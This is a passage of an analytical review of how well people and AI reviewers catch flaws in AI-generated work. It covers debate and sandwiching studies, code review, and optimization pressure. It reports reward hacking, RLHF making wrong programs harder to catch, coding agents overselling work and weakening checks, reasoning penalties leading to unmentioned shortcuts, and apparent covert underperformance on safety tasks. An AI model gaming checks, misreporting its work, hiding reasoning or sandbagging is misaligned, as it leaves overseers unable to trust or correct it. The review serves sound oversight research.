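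Before they talked to the model, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by always copying the model's direct answer. They fell short of that even though the researchers had taught them questioning techniques that seemed to help in Anthropic's experiment, such as asking for specific facts and cross-examining the model about each possible answer.

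Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which was meant to stop them from settling on one too early. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned test showed no significant benefit. They did better on questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers noticed this in an exploratory analysis, so another experiment should test it. Some participants also knew that they could earn £6 if an AI imitating their questioning became much more accurate. This made no significant difference, although the reward depended on more than their own answers.

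Participants still gave the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had drawn out contradictions or combined several pieces of information. The 38% isn't comparable with the repair rates in the coding studies, because people can pick the right one of two answers by luck but can rarely repair a program that way.

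In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants could use the web to check long answers from GPT-4, and some also had guidance from the model on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The overconfidence in the coding studies may therefore not be limited to code, or to people who don't check.

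### Why the NYU code debates stopped

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how researchers at New York University tried to create a much larger gap. They asked people with no programming experience which of two outputs a short Python function would produce. In some trials, two AI models debated, each defending a different output. In others, which the researchers called consultancy, one model argued for a single output, which was correct half of the time. Five people judged ten debates and ten consultancies in each of two pilots.

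| Pilot | Correct after a debate | Correct after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier functions, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder functions, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Non-programmers were right 19 times out of 20 after a consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. The researchers saw this as a sign that the experiment had failed. They wanted to know whether debate protects people from a persuasive and dishonest expert, so they first needed a model that could fool people when it argued alone, and theirs argued badly. For example, one function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the text "Hello world". The right answer is zero, but a model defending an answer of one appealed to the function's "metaphorical" meaning and didn't convince the judge.

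Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions suggested misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched from defending the wrong answer to defending the right one. On harder questions it had less trouble defending wrong answers, but the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes. The researchers dropped the project in this form because of these problems. They don't count it as evidence against debate, and there were too few trials for the lower accuracy after debates to mean much. The gap between judges and debaters was smaller than intended because at least one judge worked out the program's answer step by step.

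### Can novices stand in for experts?

Critics of these experiments object that a novice judging human-level work may not resemble an expert judging work that no human could do. A novice who doubts a claim about contract law can check a textbook. The model's help may also come indirectly from human experts, because it learned from their writing. No comparable writing exists for work beyond human ability.

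Experienced researchers know how to design a test, look for hidden assumptions and demand evidence, even on an unfamiliar problem. Most participants in these experiments were online workers with a few minutes per question. An expert might therefore cope better with a large gap between themselves and the AI than a novice does with a smaller one, so poor results from novices don't prove that experts will fail.

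Defenders of using weaker overseers can reply that it lets researchers study a real gap between overseer and model while someone can still grade the result. If an oversight method can't help novices do better than they would by copying a model that is wrong a quarter of the time, it needs further evidence before anyone relies on it with a stronger model. Success would show only that the method can work across one kind of gap.

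The NYU project suggests that later experiments would benefit from confirming that the model can mislead an unaided overseer before testing a method meant to prevent it. Researchers could also repeat an experiment with novices, students and specialists, and with models of different strengths. Novices would be reasonable substitutes for experts if accuracy depended mainly on the gap in ability between overseer and model, but not if specialists did much better than novices at the same gap.

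### Which differences weaken the inference

The low detection rates in these studies are weaker evidence about a company's reviewers, because the company can tell them what to look for. Doing so made a large difference in several experiments and costs almost nothing. A company can also recruit people who know the relevant flaws. For ordinary code with known risks, I expect a well-instructed specialist team to catch considerably more than most study participants did.

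Higher stakes and pay are weaker reasons to discount the studies. The experiments give little support to the idea that participants failed mainly because they had nothing to lose, but they don't rule out that higher stakes or pay would help, particularly when a mistake could cause a catastrophe. Deadlines, long queues and rewards for shipping could also make real overseers check less than participants did, which is a reason to apply the findings to busy review teams. However, nobody has measured how strong these pressures are at AI companies.

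Expertise is a reason to expect better results than in the studies on work where reviewers know more than the system about a likely flaw. If the system knows more, experts may have little advantage over students, and the sandwiching experiments become more relevant than the coding studies. Those experiments give some reason to expect misplaced trust in that case too, but they can't be used to estimate how often an expert would approve a wrong answer.

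## What changes as models become more capable

Even a well-chosen team of reviewers won't oversee the same model for long. When a more capable model replaces it, four things change:

- The new model makes fewer mistakes, so fewer flaws get through.
- Its remaining mistakes are rarer and often subtler, so reviewers catch a smaller share of them.
- It produces more work, which gives flaws more chances to get through and leaves less time for each check.
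- It can help with the checking, so more flaws may come to light, unless reviewers stop looking for themselves.

The invented example below leaves out AI help with checking. All of its flaw rates, detection rates and volumes are assumptions.

| Scenario | Outputs | Flawed | Share of flaws caught | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 30 | 40% | 18 |
| Better model, same volume | 100 | 3 | 10% | 2.7 |
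| Better model, 20 times the volume | 2,000 | 60 | 10% | 54 |

Each output is safer with the better model, but the volume is higher, so three times as many flaws get through in total. That total matters more than the safety of each output to a company that could suffer a disaster from a single flaw.

Most of this increase comes from the larger volume of code. Even if reviewers still caught 40% of flaws, 36 would get through, twice as many as before. Growth was smaller in the open-source projects studied by Bodkin and colleagues, where regular contributors submitted a median of 2.8 times as much code as before. With that growth, only about 8 flaws would get through, fewer than half the original number.

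Records from working teams suggest that the total can rise. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the developers' gains from AI. Extra volume alone wouldn't raise incidents per pull request, so the changes may have become larger or worse, or reviewers may have checked them less well.

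### Rare flaws are easier to miss

The assumed fall in detection from 40% to 10% has two possible causes, rarity and subtlety. Psychologists have studied rarity for decades, mostly with visual search tasks such as checking X-ray images of luggage for weapons. When weapons become rare, people miss a larger share of them. Miss rates can rise from 10% to 30–40% with no other change to the task.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people performed when about half the images contained a target and when fewer did, usually 2–5%. Rarity had no significant effect on people's ability to tell targets from other objects, but it made them much less ready to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations. This drop in readiness did not differ significantly between novices and professional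 screeners or radiologists. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

The problem is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that neither having two people search together nor forcing people to respond more slowly helped. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection but also caused more false alarms. Adding independent reviewers may also help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who all see few targets can develop the same bias, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

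An email experiment is closer to code review, because participants had to read. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to handle, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them.

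Code review differs from these tasks in ways that could change the size of the effect and perhaps its direction. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but code reviewers rarely get such feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people who saw fewer targets began to count borderline cases as targets. A reviewer who rarely finds a real bug might start objecting to trivial matters in the same way.

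Baggage screeners also know what they are looking for, but many participants in the coding-agent experiment didn't. Being more willing to report a flaw wouldn't have helped those participants. We can therefore learn about rare flaws from the visual search research, but little about subtle ones. The research suggests that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, which seems likely to happen with code too. I expect rarity to lower detection in code review, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from studies of X-ray images.

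The coding experiments probably overstate how well people would oversee a model that rarely errs, because participants encountered flaws often. Half of the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues showed to participants were wrong, and four of the six tasks in the coding-agent experiment involved a defect. Flaws were common because studying rare ones takes many more tasks. The coding-agent experiment yielded 71 silent defects from 216 tasks. If only 3% of tasks had contained one, it would have needed almost 2,400 tasks to yield as many.

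### When checking less makes sense

As Holstein and colleagues showed, accepting an AI's answer can be the rational choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how long a rational worker should spend checking a draft, given the cost of missing a defect. Let κ be the average time needed to find a defect that is present, c the cost of a missed defect, and R the cost of repairing one that the worker finds, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with a defect is above

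q† = κ / (c − R)

If a defect takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and loses 600 if missed, the threshold is about 0.85%. When the model's error rate is above that, a worker following the best policy lets through about 0.85 defective drafts per 100, however good the model is. The worker catches 97% of defects when the model errs in 30% of drafts, but only 72% when it errs in 3%. The detection rate falls even though the worker knows the error rate and checks the right amount. At the same rate of missed defects per draft, twenty times as many drafts would mean twenty times as many missed defects.

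The result is worse if the worker trusts the model too much. In the 30% case, a worker who believes that the error rate is only 3% lets through about 8.5 defective drafts in 100, ten times as many as under the best policy. Workers also have to check many drafts to find out whether a model is good enough to leave unchecked. In Lijo's example, the worker would need 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the threshold.

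Lijo tested how misplaced trust affected an AI reviewer that checked figures in short briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Lijo used only one model and told it the costs explicitly, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about people. The formulas also rely on simplifying assumptions, such as that each draft has at most one important defect.

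### How quickly user studies age

A careful study can become a poor guide to current tools within a year. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organization METR studied 16 developers working on software projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised many people because most earlier experiments had found that AI saved time.

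METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The estimate for the returning developers had changed from a slowdown to a speedup, although both new intervals include the possibility of no effect.

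METR considers the new data only very weak evidence about the size of any speedup. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment probably missed the work on which AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

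In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial admits to having held back important tasks even in that trial, and warns that citing its result three months later would be a mistake. *Vibe Coding* misreports the follow-up, saying it left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged" when the estimate had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster.

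METR's trials show that a new generation of tools can reverse a result. They measured speed, so they don't show whether people became better or worse at catching flaws. An experiment on oversight that needs a group without AI would face the same recruitment problem. Experiments in which everyone uses AI, like the coding-agent study, avoid this problem, but they still test people only with the models of a particular year.

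### When the overseer and the system both improve

Instead of measuring one model at a time, researchers can study how success at oversight changes as ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini". They gave each model a separate score for each role, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If E_G and E_H are the two players' scores in a game, the Guard's chance of winning is

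p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard whose score equals its opponent's has a 50% chance of winning, and one 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model can play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once further ability no longer helps.

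| Game | Overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success, 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Saboteurs improve, overseers barely do | 10.0% |
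| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, the escaping AI barely does | 9.4% |

The success rates are calculated from the fitted trends. They account for a chain of overseers like the one Garriga-Alonso proposed, which fails if any step fails. Debate's result looks best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

These trends show that greater capability can make oversight easier or harder, depending on whether the overseer's skill or the system's grows faster. In the code game, more capable saboteurs were better at producing faults that worked, but no better at hiding those faults. The game therefore doesn't support the assumption that a better model's flaws are harder to spot, at least when the model plants them on request.

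The games are weak evidence about human overseers because no person played the overseer. We can't place a person on the same scale of general ability, and people get tired, hurry and lose interest, which the games didn't test. They can also ask a colleague or spend another day on a problem. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden faults were often obvious to humans and that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. The study is most useful for its method, which researchers could apply to people by giving the same reviewers work from models of different strengths.

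### What AI reviewers catch

AI help with checking is the change most likely to improve oversight, and companies already use it widely. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI. It can search the whole project and run code, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people.

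Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer miss some real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. This trade-off becomes harder as flaws become rarer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as code reviewers at three levels of effort. Across all nine settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of wrong code changes and 9% of correct ones. If those rates applied to the 2,000 outputs in the invented example, the reviewers would reject about 25 flawed outputs and 166 sound ones. Only about one rejection in eight would be justified, and people might soon learn to ignore the rejections.

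Shen and colleagues tested whether models would accept 55 wrong code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter tests or an inspection. The strongest model, Opus, accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort, with almost no difference between medium and high. The acceptance rate was at least 45% in every setting. However, for 32 of the 55 changes, the instructions may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

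AI reviewers do better on another test and are improving fast. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 old code changes containing bugs that people had later confirmed and fixed. A reviewer succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug. The best success rate rose from 47.7% for a model released in February 2026 to 71.9% for one released in July. The newer model found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the code, which is good evidence that AI can catch flaws human reviewers miss.

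The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found, and these may be the hardest. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes, on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of a program, and on one company's private code. Even a correct comment helps only if somebody acts on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been right but trivial.

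### How people use an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. They worked alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers presented this last review as AI-written too.

Developers who were given GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not report a larger number of serious ones. Both GPT-4's review and a perfect review drew developers' attention to the lines they mentioned and away from the rest of the program. Even the perfect review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. It is a good sign that they weren't simply copying the comments, but an imperfect review could still draw attention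 away from a flaw it missed. The experiment needs repeating because most of the planted problems concerned maintainability rather than wrong behavior, and GPT-4 is much weaker than current reviewers.

Trust can also change what people look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 of 32 participants said they judged code differently if it was labeled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and paid more attention to readability and consistency, which would make it harder for them to notice that a tidy program was wrong. Effort matters too. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

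Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. That mistake would be worse with a reviewer that stays silent when it is unsure. They also report that fewer merged changes at OpenAI have needed later bug fixes, which suggests that the reviewer has helped overall. However, they give no figures, and other tools may have improved at the same time.

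Some teams have already handed much of their code review to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a company that told its staff to double their output with AI, after which AI review largely replaced human review. In the projects examined by *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, AI agents were the only recorded reviewers on 58% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests and found that some uses of AI agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better review practice. The study looked for warning signs such as very large changes and did not count missed bugs.

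The harm from over-relying on an AI reviewer depends on how many flaws people would have caught. Suppose the AI finds 55% of the 60 flaws in the invented example, the share Opus found at high effort in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. That leaves 27. If people would catch 10% of those, giving up human review lets through about 3 more flaws (27 instead of 24). If they would catch 40%, it lets through about 11 more (27 instead of 16). This assumes that the flaws the AI misses are no harder for people to find than the others, which is probably too optimistic.

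### Projecting old detection rates

We can't apply a detection rate from an old study to a more capable model. The rate depends on how common and how subtle the flaws were, how much work people had to check, and what help they had, and all of these change with the model. The 39% repair rate from the coding-agent experiment could therefore be too high for a future reviewer who rarely sees a flaw, or too low for one with a good AI assistant. We also can't adjust the rate by adding up the separate effects, because they influence one another. For example, an AI reviewer that removes the obvious flaws also makes flaws rarer for the people who check after it.

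Whenever a company adopts a new model, it could measure again how often its reviewers catch planted flaws. It would need to plant flaws rarely enough that reviewers don't come to expect them, and to test reviewers with the AI tools they normally use. Reusing the same flaws would show whether reviewers had become less careful or their tools had improved. The company would also need to add examples of the new model's mistakes, because reviewers who catch the older flaws may still miss these.

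## Accidental errors and flaws shaped by optimization

A new model's mistakes depend partly on how its developer trained it. Suppose an agent writes the gym's billing program and leaves out refunds. It may have misread the instructions. It may have learned in training that a program without refunds passes the usual tests as well as a complete one. Or it may have known that refunds mattered, left them out anyway and hidden this from the person in charge. The code is the same in all three cases, and the same test exposes the error.

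The origin of a flaw still matters because it affects which flaws the reviewer will face next. Accidental mistakes occur regardless of how well reviewers spot them, so a reviewer who learns to test refunds will catch more of them. Selected flaws are common because similar flaws got past a check during training. If the developer adds a refund test to training, the model will probably learn to handle refunds, but its remaining flaws will tend to be ones the new test also misses. Deliberately hidden flaws depend on what the system expects its overseer to examine, so they could change as soon as the system learns of a new check.

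Selected flaws come from optimization pressure, which is training or selection that favors outputs that pass a check, whether or not they are right. This often leads to reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early example in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it instead, which fooled the person watching. Explaining this behavior doesn't require assuming that the claw intended to deceive anyone.

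The line between selected and hidden flaws is less clear in current models, which often write out their reasoning before they act. In one set of tests that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and models often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. A model that writes down its plan to game a test does more than the claw did, but it isn't hiding the plan.

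Most of the coding studies tested accidental mistakes or defects that researchers had planted. Dissanayake and colleagues chose defects that would pass the supplied checks, which is a mild form of selection, but they didn't choose defects that earlier participants had missed. Oh and colleagues deliberately set up their assistants to suggest insecure code, but the flaws were well-known security weaknesses.

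### How selection lowers the detection rate

Selection can make reviewers less effective without any intent to deceive them, as an invented example shows. Half of a model's flaws are easy to catch and half are hard, and reviewers catch 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Out of 100 flaws, they catch 40 easy ones and 5 hard ones, or 45% overall.

Of the 55 flaws that get through, 10 are easy and 45 are hard. Suppose the developer then trains the model on the approved work, and the model's later flaws occur in the same proportions. About 82% of those flaws are hard, so the same reviewers, working just as carefully, catch only 23% of the total. Further rounds of training lower that rate further.

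| Rounds of selection | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| One | 18% | 82% | 23% |
| Two | 5% | 95% | 13% |
| Three | 1% | 99% | 11% |

The rate approaches 10%, the rate for hard flaws alone. More generally, if *m* is the average detection rate and *v* is the variance of the rates (a standard measure of how much they differ from flaw to flaw), the rate after one round is

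*m* − *v* / (1 − *m*)

In the example, *m* is 0.45 and *v* is 0.1225, so the detection rate falls by about 0.22. If every flaw were equally hard to catch, *v* would be zero and selection would have no effect. To predict the effect of selection, we therefore need to know how much detection rates vary between flaws, as well as the average rate from a user study.

The repair rate varied a great deal between tasks in the coding-agent experiment. If later defects were spread across tasks in the same proportions as the 43 that participants left in place, the overall repair rate would fall from 39% to 32%, and then to 27% after a second round. These figures rest on about twelve attempts at each task, so they only illustrate how large the effect might be. The invented example produces a much steeper fall because its flaws differ more.

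Fewer flaws can get through review even when the detection rate falls. If training removes the 45 flaws that reviewers caught and adds no new ones, 55 remain, and about 43 of those get through the next review, down from 55 in the first. If other flaws replace the 45, the total stays at 100 and about 77 get through. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether training makes the work better or only makes it look better. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024.

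### Training a model to pass a weak check

Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer collects people's judgments of a model's outputs, builds an automatic score that imitates those judgments, and trains the model to score well. The researchers distinguished between an output's correctness, a person's approval of it, and the score it earns in training. Developers want correct outputs, but training directly rewards only the score.

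For the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues first ran a pilot study of how people check code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers then designed a reward based on this behavior. Each problem had about 34 tests, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, which was close to the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between human judgments and the program's true correctness (0.49).

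The model had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The researchers first taught it to imitate correct solutions and then trained it on the two-test reward. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs it wrote before and after the reward training. They didn't know which version had written a program, and nobody judged the same problem twice. In a parallel experiment, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, along with its arguments for those answers. The researchers ran this experiment with two reward models, one built from judgments of similar answers and one from general preferences between chatbot replies.

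| Task and reward | Evaluations that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Code, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

On code, the approval rate for all programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The false approval rate rose by 18.3 points, as evaluators went from rejecting about 70% of wrong programs to about 52%. The researchers calculated this rate only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise doesn't come from comparing different problems.

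Evaluators were at least as careful with programs from the later version, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests, but those tests revealed less. Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the evaluator's first test, while the later version produced wrong programs that passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. The later version's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and had fewer of the obvious edge-case errors that evaluators looked for first.

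In one case, evaluators could easily see the mistake in the earlier version's program because it was in a clearly separated function. The later version's program had tangled, nested loops, so the evaluators relied on tests, and it passed all of them. However, it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

Wen and colleagues also trained a comparison model that was rewarded only when its program passed every test in the collection. It wrote correct programs more often, and false approvals rose much less than they had with the two-test reward. Evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program was right. Training against a check can make oversight easier if the check is good. The harm in the main experiment seems to have come from rewarding programs for passing two easy tests, which they could do without being right.

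The error rate rose for nine of the ten code evaluators in this experiment, but with so few people the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators had ten minutes and worked on competition-style problems, and the researchers didn't compare evaluators of different ability. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, so the percentages reflect the models of 2024. The experiment is still important because it is the only study described here that measured how the same people judged the same model before and after optimization.

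The study by Wen and colleagues also suggests that a method that detects flaws planted on purpose may fail on flaws that training favored, which is a reason to treat the two separately. An earlier research team had trained a model to write flawed programs when its input contained a secret trigger. A detector that uses a model's internal activity scored 99.3% at identifying those programs, where guessing would score 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, whose flaws training had favored, it did little better than guessing.

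### Critics and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. They question whether this experiment shows how strongly ordinary training gives a model an incentive to mislead people, though they don't dispute that training on human approval can create one.

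Their criticism is most damaging to the question-answering experiments. The reward model was not given the passage that a question was about, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right and could reward only arguments that sounded convincing. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages left out information needed to answer the question. Without that information, the model could do little except guess and argue well. In their rerun of the original setup, it gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

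They then repeated the training for the general reward with full passages, a newer model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the training score, to over 70%. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other two changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The original pattern therefore depended on details of the model or the instructions as well as on the missing text. They didn't have the resources to test the new model and the new instructions separately, and they didn't repeat the human evaluations.

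Chandna and colleagues found a milder problem in the programming experiment. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. They say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on code, but they didn't rerun that training with the problem fixed. The comparison model probably had the same length limits. If it did, those limits can't be the main cause, because false approvals rose much less when only the reward was different.

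In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately built flawed rewards to imitate supervisors with limited time and information. They never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and they say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They accept that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable. A reader commenting on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, was unconvinced because the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice and later papers had cited it that way.

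The critics are right that the question-answering results are poor evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is stronger, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Training a model against a weak check that resembles what reviewers do can make its wrong programs harder for those reviewers to catch. Neither side's experiments show how often this happens in commercial training.

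### Reward hacking in 2026

Newer models often exploit checks, but almost none of the evidence for this measures how well people notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) examined runs that had counted as successes on its software tasks. On tasks that would take a skilled person more than eight hours, at least 16% of those successes were illegitimate. Cheating was much less common on easier tasks. The reviewers found this cheating, but METR didn't plant any to see how much they would miss, so the report doesn't measure how well overseers catch it.

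More capable models aren't reliably more or less prone to reward hacking. Rogero reports that two sets of tests found more of it in more capable models, each with one company's models as an exception, while a third found less. UK AISI concludes from its own evaluations that the techniques used to train a model strongly influence its cheating. Predicting a new model's flaws therefore requires knowing how its developer trained it as well as how capable it is.

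A low rate of observed cheating is hard to interpret for the same reason as a falling detection rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR found it reassuring that the model's cheating was obvious, since people would probably notice more serious problems too. METR added that it could be more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection.

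Coding agents also mislead people about the work they have done. The research organization Transluce analyzed transcripts of real coding sessions for overselling, which includes declaring incomplete tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. It found overselling in 34.7% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset collected by Baumann and colleagues, but in only 5.7% of its own staff's sessions. Nearly 2% of the SWE-chat sessions contained severe cases of overselling or of weakening the checks on the agent's work, according to Rogero. An AI judge classified the transcripts, and people checked some of its decisions. The developers in these sessions were overseeing agents in real work, but the analysis doesn't report how often they recognized a false claim.

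Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 article from Redwood Research gives a more detailed account of working with such agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He often thought a project was going well and later found that the agent had done much less than its summaries implied. Agents tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where failure would have been visible, and to produce long lists of what they had completed. When he asked an agent directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually said it hadn't.

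Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers, which helped on straightforward work. On harder work, a misleading summary sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could look better than honest ones that had achieved more, so choosing the run with the best review could select for cheating.

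He suspects the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where an output can earn reward by seeming complete. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a hidden plan to sabotage the work. His account fits the idea of selected flaws, but he didn't compare models trained in different ways, so he can't confirm the cause. He also uses agents on unusually difficult projects with little supervision, which probably makes these problems more common than in ordinary programming.

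Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks equally close to the limits of the models' ability. He expected it to persist on work that experts find very hard to judge. If he is right, people who judge models by their ordinary coding work would increasingly overestimate how honestly the models report on safety research.

### When the check is the model's own reasoning

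Developers can read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it took a shortcut, but that reasoning can also come under optimization pressure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the main results, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

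In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had applied the penalty to the reasoning by accident. They cite the result as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

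The pattern resembles the invented example, with the shortcuts the model mentioned as the easy flaws. If an overseer had caught all of these and no others, the detection rate would have fallen from 89% to 64% during training. That overseer could also have overestimated the improvement. Google tested no human overseers in this run, so we don't know whether people would have noticed the unmentioned shortcuts by examining the solutions.

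Training penalized reasoning that mentioned a shortcut, so such reasoning became rarer. This doesn't show that the model decided to hide anything, but the effect on an overseer is much the same as if it had concealed its shortcuts deliberately.

OpenAI reported a possible case of deliberate concealment in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task was framed as safety research and about 16% when a matched task was framed as capabilities research. Its responses didn't disclose that the work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so it's unclear how far the model was acting on purpose. The result also doesn't show how often human reviewers would detect such work. But it is a clear reason not to assume that all poor work from a model is accidental.

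### Do recent user studies already include this pressure?

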